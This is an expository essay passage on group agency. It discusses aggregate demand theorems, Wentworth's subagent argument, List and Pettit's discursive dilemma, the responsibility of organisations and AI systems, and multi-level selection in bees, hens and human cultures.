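Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s that such behaviour can take almost any form. Economists had long asked which patterns of demand could come from one rational consumer, and according to *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes (2012)*, the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorems put the same question about the total demand of a market. They concern excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, lists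 three properties that carry over from individuals to the total:

- it changes continuously as prices change;
- its total value is zero, because people can spend only what their goods are worth;
- only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu showed that total excess demand need not have any properties beyond these three. For any function that has all three, some group of ordinary rational consumers has exactly that function as its total excess demand, if we ignore prices below some level, which can be as close to zero as we like. The weak axiom is not one of the three, so total demand need not look like the demand of any rational consumer. Kirman and Koch proved much the same even for consumers with identical tastes and almost equal incomes.

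Kirman used these results to attack the common macroeconomic practice of modelling all the consumers in an economy as one "representative individual" who maximises utility. Even when such an individual's choices match the total, a change in policy may affect some people and not others, so that the individual no longer represents them. An example by Michael Jerison shows that the representative can even "prefer" one situation to another when every person it represents prefers the second.

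Later work supports Kirman. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that a representative who inherits the structure of people's preferences exists only under strong restrictions, including utility that is linear in what a person receives. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy of varied households and found that explaining its totals as the choices of one household required giving that household unstable or oddly shaped preferences.

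The theorems show what total demand could look like, but real demand may be better behaved. Kirman himself describes results by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont in which wide differences in income or taste make total demand more regular. In Grandmont's example, it is well behaved even if people only stay within their budgets, without maximising anything. This helps economists who want stable markets, but it also makes orderly total demand poor evidence that the market has wants.

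### A market that nobody can exploit

There is another argument that markets have goals. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, so others can repeatedly take her money. Financial markets are very hard to exploit in this way. Results known as coherence theorems seem to imply that a system that cannot be exploited acts as if it had a utility function, so a market should have one too.

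In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out a gap in this argument. A committee of two might need unanimous agreement to change its pizza topping. If one member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, the committee will keep whichever of the two it already has. It isn't indifferent between them, since a small bribe to switch would not change its decision if one member would still be worse off. Nobody can exploit it, because it never accepts a change that makes either member worse off. Wentworth argues that a market works like this committee, and that its choices depend on a hidden state, the distribution of wealth among its traders.

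For example, suppose the optimist from the prediction market always spends three-quarters of her wealth on peppers and the rest on mushrooms, the sceptic does the reverse, and a shop sells both at 1 each. If the event happened, the optimist has 80 to spend and the sceptic has 20, so together they buy 65 peppers and 35 mushrooms. If it did not, the optimist has 30 and the sceptic has 70, so they buy 40 peppers and 60 mushrooms.

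The shop then closes and a stranger offers them a swap. If they have standard utility functions that produce this spending, the pair who hold 65 peppers will refuse to trade 25 peppers for 26 mushrooms, because no division of the result would leave both people at least as well off. The pair who hold 60 mushrooms will refuse to trade 25 mushrooms for 26 peppers. No single ranking of the totals fits both refusals, and an outsider who saw only the shop's prices could not predict which offer the pair would refuse.

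### Can the traders agree on one goal?

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets (2023)* is Nate Soares's account of a conversation in which he disputed Wentworth's conclusion. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with risks from advanced AI. He replies that a market can have preferences about who holds what, even if it has none about the totals. Wentworth answers that it would still pass up certain gains. One offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob the second, though together the offers would give Alice two more peppers and leave Bob no worse off. According to Soares, sensible traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob one of the peppers.

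Wentworth came to agree. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he co-wrote, argues that members with vetoes have a reason to make a deal that removes the gaps in their joint preferences. In its example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to change the topping. John blocks any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

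Before the offers begin, John could promise not to block the first change in return for David's promise not to block the second. If one kind of offer is more common, the deal might favour one of them, so they let chance decide which promises take effect. They set the odds so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. With invented percentages, the deal might work out as follows:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility | Chance without the deal | Chance with the deal |
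|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 30% | 20% |

John's average utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2, and David's from 2.0 to 2.1. Members can gain from deals like this, so *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that they will tend to end up acting on a single utility function. It asks economists who say that real markets have no representative agent why they haven't become rich by arranging the missing deals and taking a cut.

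The argument is convincing for two people choosing a pizza, but much less so for the world wheat market. The deal requires people to find one another, make binding promises before they know which offers will come, and agree on how to divide the gains. *Why Not Subagents?* itself warns that bargaining may break down, and that members who expect different offers may find no odds they both accept. It suggests that bets or insurance could sometimes help.

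Some people do get rich by arranging deals of this kind, including insurers and the bankers who organise mergers. But each deal covers only a few parties and risks, and a contract among all wheat traders about every future trade would surely cost more than an arranger could earn from it. Soares accepts that many existing systems pass up certain gains, but he expects much more capable agents, including advanced AI systems, to find ways of taking them. He may be right, but his prediction doesn't describe today's traders.

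Present markets therefore have something close to beliefs but no comparable goals. In the bet between the optimist and the sceptic, the event happened and money moved to the trader whose forecast had been better, so the market's next forecast rose for a good reason. The same transfer raised the pair's purchases of peppers from 55 to 65, although the event had nothing to do with peppers. Outcomes can't show that a taste for mushrooms was a mistake, as they can with a poor forecast, so betting tends to improve a market's forecasts without giving its traders a common aim. To get one, they would have to make an agreement and keep to it, as the fishing crews did when they formed a cooperative.

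## When does an organisation hold views that its members do not?

Unlike wheat traders, organisations have a standing agreement about who decides what. A court, a company or a trade union can take a position, record it and act on it for years. List and Pettit's theory of group agents explains how such a position can belong to the organisation even when most of its members reject it.

Their book *Group Agency*, as summarised in Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), sets the same three conditions as List's organisational view: representational states (beliefs), motivational states (desires) and the capacity to act on them.

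The fishing cooperative meets all three. Its register lists eleven boats, its rules allow ten, and its officers fine the owner of the eleventh.

An agent's beliefs must also be reasonably consistent. If the register listed ten boats and the patrol's log listed eleven, the officers would have grounds both to fine the owner and to leave him alone. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) quotes List and Pettit's point that an agent acting on inconsistent attitudes will end up supporting actions it can't carry out. A group can have this problem even when every member's attitudes are consistent.

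### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q). List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take this example from legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager.

| | Valid contract (p)? | Breach (q)? | Liable (p and q)? |
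|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority judgements contradict one another. The judges find the defendant not liable if they vote only on the verdict, but liable if they vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, since it can affect any group that has to take a position on connected questions.

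The split can be more extreme. In another of their examples, workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers accepts two of these claims and rejects a different one. Every claim passes by two votes to one, although all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

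### Why a better voting rule does not help

One might blame majority voting, but List and Pettit proved that the problem is much more general. Their theorem covers any rule that turns members' judgements on p, q, "p and q" and its negation into judgements for the group. They assume that each member's judgements meet three standards, and they ask the same of the group's:

- **Completeness:** for every proposition, one accepts either it or its negation.
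- **Consistency:** one never accepts both.
- **Deductive closure:** one accepts any proposition under consideration that follows from the others one accepts.

They also place three conditions on the rule:

- **Universal domain:** it works for every combination of judgements that rational members might hold.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which judgements, so nobody's opinion has extra weight.
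- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule for two or more people can satisfy all six requirements.

The three judges show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges support it, so the court must treat equally popular propositions alike. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "he is not liable" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the first two imply that he is liable, which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to find him liable, but liability implies a contract, which the court has not accepted.

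This argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires one supporter or unanimity. It extends to five judges if we add one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. The three propositions then have three supporters each, and the same argument works for any larger odd number. If the number of judges is even, suppose half think the defendant liable and half do not. The court must then either accept both answers, which is inconsistent, or accept neither, which is incomplete. List and Pettit compare the result to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining preferences.

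Systematicity is the most demanding condition, as they acknowledge. A court that reasons from premises to a verdict has good reason to treat the premises differently from the verdict. Rational groups are therefore still possible, but the theorem shows that no group can guarantee rationality if it follows its members' opinions on each question separately.

### Premises, feedback and other ways out

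A court can avoid the contradiction by voting on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it, then deriving its verdict from the results. It then finds the defendant liable, even though two of its three judges think he is not. By the same method, the workers give up a pay rise that all of them wanted to keep. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group with declared purposes will face this dilemma and must apply reason at the level of the group.

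Premise-based voting only works if members agree on which questions are the premises, and they may not. It also gives them a reason to vote dishonestly. Judge 1 believes that there was a contract but no breach, so she thinks the defendant is not liable. If she falsely denies the contract as well, that premise fails by two votes to one, and the court finds him not liable.

A group can also use feedback. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If it has also ruled out borrowing, it must cut other spending, but in September a majority might vote against that. In the "straw-vote procedure" from *Group Agency*, members compare each new vote with the group's earlier commitments and decide what to revise if they conflict. They might accept the spending cuts or abandon the tax promise. The party's programme is then consistent,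 but unless some members change their minds, it includes a position that most of them voted against.

A group can also avoid the dilemma by accepting only what more than two-thirds of its members accept. If a court under this rule finds that there was a contract and a breach, fewer than a third of its judges reject each finding. Fewer than two-thirds can then reject liability, so the court cannot contradict itself by rejecting it. But our three judges would reach no decision on any of the three questions.

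A group can also let one person decide, or use majority voting and hope that its members' opinions fit the following pattern. Suppose we can arrange an odd number of members from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes are on one side and those who say no are on the other. Majority voting then gives the group exactly the opinions of the person in the middle, which are consistent. In both cases one member holds all of the group's views, whereas premise-based voting and feedback can give the group a set of views that no member holds.

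### Real, but nothing extra

List and Pettit think that a group agent is real, yet consists of nothing beyond its members and their organisation. A second court shows how both can be true. Two of its judges find neither a contract nor a breach, while the third finds both. As in the first court, one judge thinks the defendant liable and two do not, but under premise-based voting the first court finds him liable and the second does not. We therefore cannot tell what a court holds just from what its judges think about liability, but we can if we know all their judgements and the voting rule.

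*Group agency and supervenience* (2006) calls this dependence "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise". List and Pettit conclude that "the court finds him liable" isn't just shorthand for what most judges think, because the court's view on a question need not match its members' views on that question. But the judges' opinions and their acceptance of a procedure are enough for the court to have a view.

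Townsend places this position between two older traditions. In the first, associated with Hobbes, members create a group agent by authorising some members to speak for all. Pettit thinks this makes talk of the group redundant. In the second, which Pettit traces to Hegel's influence, some further force animates the group. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006) suggests that even setwise dependence may be unnecessary. On this account, systematic feedback between the group's rationality and some members' behaviour is probably enough to remove the mystery.

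### Is the dilemma only an artefact of voting?

Townsend describes a television station that asks three viewers whether to replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men* with Olympic diving. Two want the diving, two want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and two want to keep *Mad Men*. This isn't irrational, because each majority is a different pair of viewers. The court's majorities are also different pairs of judges, so calling the court inconsistent seems to assume that it is already a single thing with beliefs, which the dilemma was supposed to help establish.

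List and Pettit's best reply is that a court has a purpose and must act, and it can't both award damages and refuse them. The viewers have no joint task, so the clash is a problem for the station. Townsend points out that it would become the viewers' problem if they bought the station.

People can share a purpose without already forming a group agent. They do so if each person intends that they achieve something together and intends to do their part because they believe the others intend the same, and if all this is common knowledge among them. Spiegel, drawing on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, contrasts people hunting an antelope together, who have a joint intention, with people running to the same shelter in a storm, who do not.

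Townsend accepts that this may explain why a group needs consistent views, but he doubts that the group could adopt a procedure for reaching them without already being an agent. He tentatively suggests that a group's status also depends on recognition by people outside it. His doubt about adopting a procedure seems answerable, since strangers can agree on the rules of a card game without becoming a group agent. The artefact objection is therefore strong against someone who polls a company's staff and reports the majority views as the company's opinions, but much weaker against a body that must act on what it decides.

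### Can individual intentions explain everything?

Kirk Ludwig offers a more thorough reduction in *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) and its sequel, *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017). If three people move a piano together, all three bring about one event, without a fourth agent called the group. They act intentionally as a group if each intends that they move the piano together according to a shared plan. Ludwig extends this to institutions through roles and proxies. An ambassador's signature can commit a state because people accept rules that give it that effect.

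This account can explain even the workers' odd decision without an extra mind that wanted the guard, because each worker intended to follow the procedure, knowing that it might produce a result they disliked. List and Pettit can accept nearly all of this as a description of how groups act, because they too think that individuals and procedures determine what a group does. They would add that no individual's opinion about the pay rise matches the company's. Predicting what the company will do next requires knowing its decision, which the workers' private opinions would not reveal. Ludwig can agree with this and still deny that the company is an additional agent.

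In *Against Group Cognitive States* (2014), Robert Rupert argues that we should not attribute mental states to groups if individuals' states already explain what the groups do. Suppose a court orders a defendant to pay. The judges believed certain things and voted, a clerk read the tally and wrote the order, and an officer read the order and collected the money. Adding that the court believed the defendant liable does not seem to identify another cause, since the written order affects events only because people read it.

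Spiegel reaches a similar conclusion. She describes the result of aggregation as individuals synchronising their behaviour, and argues that this requires no collective entities. On this view, "Russia is the aggressor" is a convenient way to describe people who have synchronised their behaviour in waging a war.

The usual reply is that an explanation in terms of individuals can be complete and still miss a pattern, as the Martians did when they predicted the stockbroker's movements. Many combinations of votes would have led to the same order, and other clerks would have carried it out. All these cases have the court's finding in common. We also explain people's actions by their beliefs, even though a complete account of their neurons would include every step in the chain of causes.

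However, the comparison with neurons is weak because a judge has opinions about contracts and a neuron doesn't, so an explanation in terms of individual judges can already use beliefs and goals. Rupert's objection therefore works well for a panel of three whose opinions we know, but less well for an insurance company that has applied the same policy for decades while its staff have changed completely. The company's recorded policy may predict its behaviour far better than anything we could learn about its present employees.

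### Evidence from human groups

Edwin Hutchins observed navigation teams aboard a US Navy ship for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and telephoned their bearings to a recorder. Another sailor drew the bearings as lines on a chart, and the lines crossed near the ship's position. The team repeated this every few minutes.

Hutchins describes a ship's navigation team that had to correct magnetic bearings by hand after the ship lost power entering harbour and its gyrocompass failed. Over dozens of bearings, the team divided up the arithmetic in different ways until it settled into an efficient pattern that nobody had designed. Hutchins concluded that such a team has cognitive properties that differ from those of its members. This is good evidence that people and instruments can carry out a calculation together. But the sailor at the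 chart could see the answer and believe it, so the team didn't need to hold a view that no member held.

Psychologists have also asked whether groups have something like general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which statisticians summarise as a general factor. Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups by testing 699 people in groups of two to five (*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, 2010).

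In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. One factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in performance. It also predicted how well the groups later played draughts against a computer, while the members' average intelligence did not significantly predict this. In the second study, with 152 groups, the factor accounted for 44 percent. Across both studies, a group's score correlated only weakly with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and somewhat more strongly with their average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people dominated the conversation tended to do worse.

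Other researchers have disputed these findings. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed the available data and argued that the factor explained little of the performance on most tasks. They also showed that a few groups making little effort could produce much of the observed pattern, because such groups would do badly at everything and make unrelated tasks seem to measure a common ability. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three new studies, in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups.

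*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, by Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted that factor better than their individual skill did. Woolley was a co-author, so this was not an independent check. In a separate meta-analysis that year, Luke Rowe, John Hattie and Robert Hester found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on separate tasks, which accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation. They judged most of the studies too small to detect such relationships reliably.

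Some groups probably perform better across many tasks than their members' abilities would suggest, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect also has little bearing on List and Pettit's claim. A team can be good at puzzles without believing anything that its members do not, and the worker-owned company has a view of its own even if it would do badly on Woolley's tests.

### Can organisations and AI systems be responsible?

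Suppose the three directors of a drug company agree to release a medicine if it is effective, has no serious side effects and can be made reliably. Each director rejects a different one of these claims, so all three think the company should not release it. But they vote on each claim separately, and each passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the medicine and patients are harmed. The directors may deserve some blame for using this procedure or for misjudging the evidence, but their combined blame may be less than the seriousness of the harm warrants.

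In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that the company itself can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A company can meet the second condition by having its board answer the question "would it be wrong to release this?", and the third by making sure staff act on the answer. Holding the company responsible need not excuse the directors. Many philosophers think responsibility also requires free will, but *Do group agents have free will?* (2023) notes that very few have examined in depth whether groups have it.

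List's 2021 article on group agency and artificial intelligence applies similar reasoning to AI systems. Organisations and some AI systems are both artificial agents that pursue goals and affect people, and List tentatively argues that either could be responsible under suitable conditions. One condition is being able to judge whether an action is wrong. This may be easier for an organisation to meet, because its members already understand moral reasons and can bring them into its decisions. A program that plans delivery routes is an agent if it represents the roads and pursues short journeys, but it isn't responsible for what it does if it can't make moral judgements.

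List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some person or organisation has agreed to accept liability. The second option is easier to apply now. A court can fine a company because the company owns property, but a fine on an AI system would have no effect unless the system had its own assets or someone else had agreed to pay.

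## What part does natural selection play in making a group act as one?

The members of a court or a company act together because they accept common procedures. A honeybee colony holds together better than most companies do, without any such agreement. Biologists explain this by natural selection, but the explanation isn't obvious, because selection usually favours whatever helps an individual leave more offspring than its neighbours, and a worker bee spends her life raising the queen's offspring instead of her own.

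Charles Darwin suggested that helpers may pass on their traits through the relatives they help, and that groups with many helpers may outdo groups with few. The second idea grew into the theory of multi-level selection, in which natural selection acts at the same time among individuals within each group and between groups.

### Selection at two levels

Suppose a population has two groups of ten. The first has eight cooperators and two defectors, and the second has two cooperators and eight defectors. Everyone starts with a fitness of 5, meaning five offspring. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness and produces a benefit of 5, which all ten members of its group, including itself, share equally. Offspring behave like their parents.

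| | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Average | Share of cooperators before | Share of cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 8 | 9 | 8.2 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Second group | 5 | 6 | 5.8 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Both together | 7.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group, because a defector in the same group gets the same benefits without contributing. Their share of the whole population still grows, because most of them live in the first group, which has 82 offspring while the second has 58.

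An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates the two effects. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives a version for a population divided into groups, which for groups of equal size we can write as:

Δz̄ = Cov(Wⱼ, Zⱼ) + E[Covⱼ(w, z)]

Here z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, so its average z̄ is the share of cooperators. Δz̄ is the change in that share. An individual's relative fitness w is its number of offspring divided by the population average, which is 7. Wⱼ and Zⱼ are the averages of w and z in group j. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and E is the average over the groups.

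The first term measures selection among groups. The groups' average numbers of offspring lie 1.2 above and below 7, and their shares of cooperators lie 0.3 above and below 0.5. Multiplying 1.2 by 0.3 and dividing by 7 gives +0.051. The second term measures selection within groups. In each group the covariance between cooperating and number of offspring is −0.16, and dividing by 7 gives −0.023. Together the terms raise the share of cooperators by 0.029, from 0.50 to about 0.53.

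Price's full equation also has a transmission term for systematic differences between parents and offspring. It is zero here, but it becomes important for human groups.

The gain depends on cooperators being unevenly spread between the groups. With five cooperators in each group, the first term would be zero and the share of cooperators would fall to 0.46. The gain also wouldn't last if the groups never mixed. The first group would eventually make up almost the whole population, and cooperators would keep losing to the defectors inside it, so cooperation can only persist if something keeps making the groups differ.

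### Is this just kin selection?

Many biologists make the same prediction without treating groups as a level of selection. They use William Hamilton's rule, which states that a helpful trait spreads if rb > c. Here c is how much helping reduces the helper's reproduction, and b is how much it increases the recipient's. Relatedness, r, is a statistical measure of how much more often helpers than non-helpers have helpers around them. A high r usually comes from family ties, since relatives share genes.

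In our example, cooperators live in groups that average 68 percent cooperators, counting themselves, and defectors live in groups that average 32 percent cooperators. The difference, r, is 0.36. Cooperation spreads because 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1. Multiplying the margin of 0.8 by the variance of the trait (0.25) and dividing by 7 again gives 0.029.

Gardner concludes that kin selection and group selection are two ways of dividing up the same total effect of selection, and that biologists spent decades arguing largely over nothing. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues (2012) deny that the two are equivalent. They compare Price's equation to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, which is true but uninformative. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to be told exactly that. He defends the equation as a definition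 of selection but grants that predicting what will happen in a particular population takes a more detailed model.

Biologists also disagree about what should count as group selection. Suppose sharp eyesight helps only its owner, and one group happens to contain more sharp-eyed members. That group has a higher average fitness, so the first term of Price's equation is positive even though nobody affects anybody else. Contextual analysis avoids counting this as group selection because it compares individuals with the same eyesight to see whether their fitness depends on their group. However, Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, object that it can detect group selection even when all groups are equally fit.

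In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson went further and argued that biologists could do without kin selection theory altogether. More than 130 biologists signed a reply defending the theory. These disputes are about which description best explains the arithmetic of the two groups, and how far such descriptions extend to more complicated cases, but they don't change the arithmetic itself.

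### When is a group itself adapted?

Selection among groups can be strong without making a group act as one. Gardner and Grafen therefore distinguish group selection, which changes how common genes are, from group adaptation, which produces traits that seem designed for the group's success. They ask when groups evolve as if each were an agent maximising its reproductive success, and answer by checking six links between selection and optimisation. One link is that if every group is already doing as well as it can, no rare new variant should spread.

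Our cooperators fail this test. When every group in the population consists entirely of cooperators, each individual has nine offspring, the best average a group can achieve. If a single defector appears in one group, it has 9.5 offspring, while its nine companions have 8.5 each. Defection spreads, even though the defector lowers its group's average to 8.6.

Two arrangements would prevent an individual from gaining by harming its group. If all the members of a group are clones, a defector's companions are defectors too, and each has only five offspring. If instead all the members reproduce equally, the defector has 8.6 offspring, the same as its companions and less than the 9 it would have had by cooperating.

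Gardner and Grafen proved that all six links hold for clonal groups, four hold when a group fully suppresses competition among genetically different members, and none is guaranteed when such members can compete. Fewer links hold under suppression because improving the group may require several members to carry a new variant, and a rare variant may not occur in enough members of the same group. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* points out that the links can be understood in two ways, with different implications. On Gardner and Grafen's account, we should expect a group to evolve into a maximising agent only if selection within it is absent or fully suppressed.

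This is a stricter standard than biologists have often used for superorganisms, colonies so integrated that one can study them as single organisms. In the early twentieth century, William Morton Wheeler compared an ant colony's queen to an egg and its castes to the tissues of a body. According to *Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019), David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober later revived the idea for colonies in which selection among groups is stronger than selection within them. By that comparison alone, our two groups of ten would qualify, since selection is stronger among them (0.051) than within them (0.023), even though defectors are gaining in both. Gardner and Grafen's standard seems the better guide to agency, because a group whose members benefit from undermining it will often not do what is best for the group.

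### Policing in the hive

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son but only 0.25 to a son of the queen, so each worker would seem to gain by laying. In 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed that other workers remove most eggs laid by workers and leave many more of the queen's. Visscher estimated that only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

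Workers police one another because the queen mates with many males, which makes most workers half-sisters. If n males father equal shares of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 0.125 + 0.25/n. With ten fathers this is 0.15, well below the 0.25 for a son of the queen. More of a worker's genes therefore reach the next generation if the colony raises the queen's sons instead of other workers' sons.

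Gardner and Grafen conclude that policing causes group adaptation rather than resulting from it. Policing evolved because of workers' interests in their own relatives, which need not match the colony's interests. But because policing removes almost all competition over reproduction, biologists can understand most traits of a honeybee colony as serving the colony.

Sterile members are neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to act as one. A group of clones can have group adaptations even if all its members breed, and sterile workers may still be in conflict with the queen over how many males and females to raise.

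In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2026) added separate classes of queens and workers to the 2009 model, with one queen and sterile workers in each colony. All six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. When workers' genes have an influence, the workers must be at least slightly related to the queen, or selection cannot pass on their improvements. If workers reproduce or a colony has several queens, all six links fail.

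Such complete monopolies are rare, according to Twyman and Gardner, and biologists have described them only in some ants and stingless bees. A honeybee colony therefore only approximates one. Gardner and Grafen think an approximation can be good enough, because the usual theory of individual adaptation also leaves out genes that bias inheritance and end up in more than half of an animal's sperm or eggs.

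### Cooperation and conflict are separate

Removing conflict doesn't guarantee that a group will do anything together. Most aphids on a stem may be clones of one mother, with almost nothing to fight over, but in many species each feeds and breeds on its own. In *Beyond Society* (2009), David Queller and Joan Strassmann therefore place groups on two axes, which measure how much the members actually cooperate and how much they conflict. They call a group an organism if its members cooperate a great deal and conflict very little.

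| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Much cooperation** | Honeybee colony | Firm with rival departments |
| **Little cooperation** | Clonal aphids on a stem | Animals fighting over territory |

Most of these placements are my own illustrations, but Queller and Strassmann do count honeybee colonies as organisms. Their axes are useful beyond biology because they describe what members do, regardless of why they do it. A group of unrelated people with strict rules could in principle score as well as a hive.

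### Hens selected by the cage

Breeders can deliberately select groups instead of individuals. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, that bred White Leghorn hens to live in shared cages, where many were dying. Muir housed each cock's offspring together, in cages of nine according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, and selected or rejected each family as a whole. For comparison, he kept an unselected line with one hen to a cage.

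Annual mortality in the group cages fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, compared with 9.1 percent among hens living alone. Average survival during the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and eggs per hen originally housed rose from 91 to 237. Hens laid more often too (68 eggs per 100 days instead of 52), but most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation.

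The unselected hens lived alone, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have fared in crowded cages by the sixth generation. Better care could therefore account for some of the fall in mortality. But the change was so large and fast that selection probably explains much of it.

Muir's groups were families, so kin selection describes the result equally well. In earlier experiments with flour beetles, Michael Wade formed groups at random and selected for larger or smaller populations. Selecting groups worked in both directions, while selecting individuals did not.

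Muir's results show that selection among groups can reduce the harm members do to one another. They don't show that a cage of hens became an agent, since the hens only had to leave one another alone to reduce that harm. On Queller and Strassmann's axes, the hens had less conflict but not necessarily more cooperation.

### Firms, states and cultures

Price's equation does not require genes. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to language, and it also works for habits that people learn or rules that firms copy. But human groups rarely meet the conditions that made the hive so unified.

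One problem is that people move between groups. If three cooperators from our first group swapped places with three defectors from the second, each group would have five cooperators and selection among groups would stop. People also keep interests outside their group. An accountant whose firm fails can join its competitor, but a sterile worker bee can pass on her genes only through relatives.

It is also unclear what counts as success for a human group. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* distinguishes two measures of a group's fitness: the average fitness of its members and the group's ability to produce new groups. A honeybee colony reproduces by swarming. A firm may make its owners rich without founding another firm, and when it buys a rival, two firms become one and neither has reproduced.

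In *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (2016), Peter Richerson and colleagues nevertheless argue that something similar has shaped human societies. Groups can stay different even when members come and go, because newcomers often adopt the norms of the people around them, and groups punish those who don't. Groups with more effective norms may then win wars, attract migrants or inspire imitation. Supporters often cite the Nuer of southern Sudan, who expanded into the territory of the neighbouring Dinka in the nineteenth century and absorbed many of them.

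Some quantitative evidence supports this. Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) estimated how much of the variation between people in neighbouring countries lies between the countries. They found about 8 percent for cultural values and about half a percent for genes. The corresponding figure in our example was 36 percent, the same as r. If we use their estimates as r in Hamilton's rule, the benefit of a cooperative trait would have to exceed about 200 times its cost for genes, but only 12.5 times for culture. Group selection can therefore act much more easily on culture than on genes, though 12.5 is still a demanding ratio.

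Cultural group selection may also be slow. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often groups died out or dispersed. They concluded that a new cultural trait would typically need 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Such a slow process could help explain old customs, but it could hardly explain the strategy of a ten-year-old firm.

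Steven Pinker had already attacked the whole approach in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). Natural selection explains apparent design, he argues, because replicators make many copies of themselves with occasional blind errors, and helpful errors become more common. States do not copy themselves in this way. We call an empire successful because it is large, rich or powerful, not because it has left many descendants, and its leaders often design its institutions deliberately. Pinker thinks calling this selection adds little to ordinary history. He also points out that people rarely sacrifice themselves for their group as bees do. They expect rewards, or someone forces them, as when states conscript soldiers.

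Suppose that in the example of the two groups of ten, a new law persuades one in ten of the defectors' offspring to cooperate after selection. Of the 140 offspring, 66 are defectors' offspring, so about 6.6 of them change, and the share of cooperators rises by another 0.047. This rise belongs to the transmission term in Price's equation, and it is almost as large as the effect of selection among groups. When leaders design rules or firms copy them, much of the change may come from transmission and little from selection.

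Pinker's objection seems right about most firms and states, whose unity comes more from contracts, laws and managers than from the failure of less unified rivals. It is weaker against Richerson and colleagues' claim, which is mainly about why some norms spread. Norms can spread through war, migration and imitation without states having offspring, and even a deliberately designed rule may survive because the groups that adopted it did well. But this doesn't make those groups superorganisms. Even *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, which uses the term more loosely for farming societies, says that no humans are superorganisms in the way insects are.

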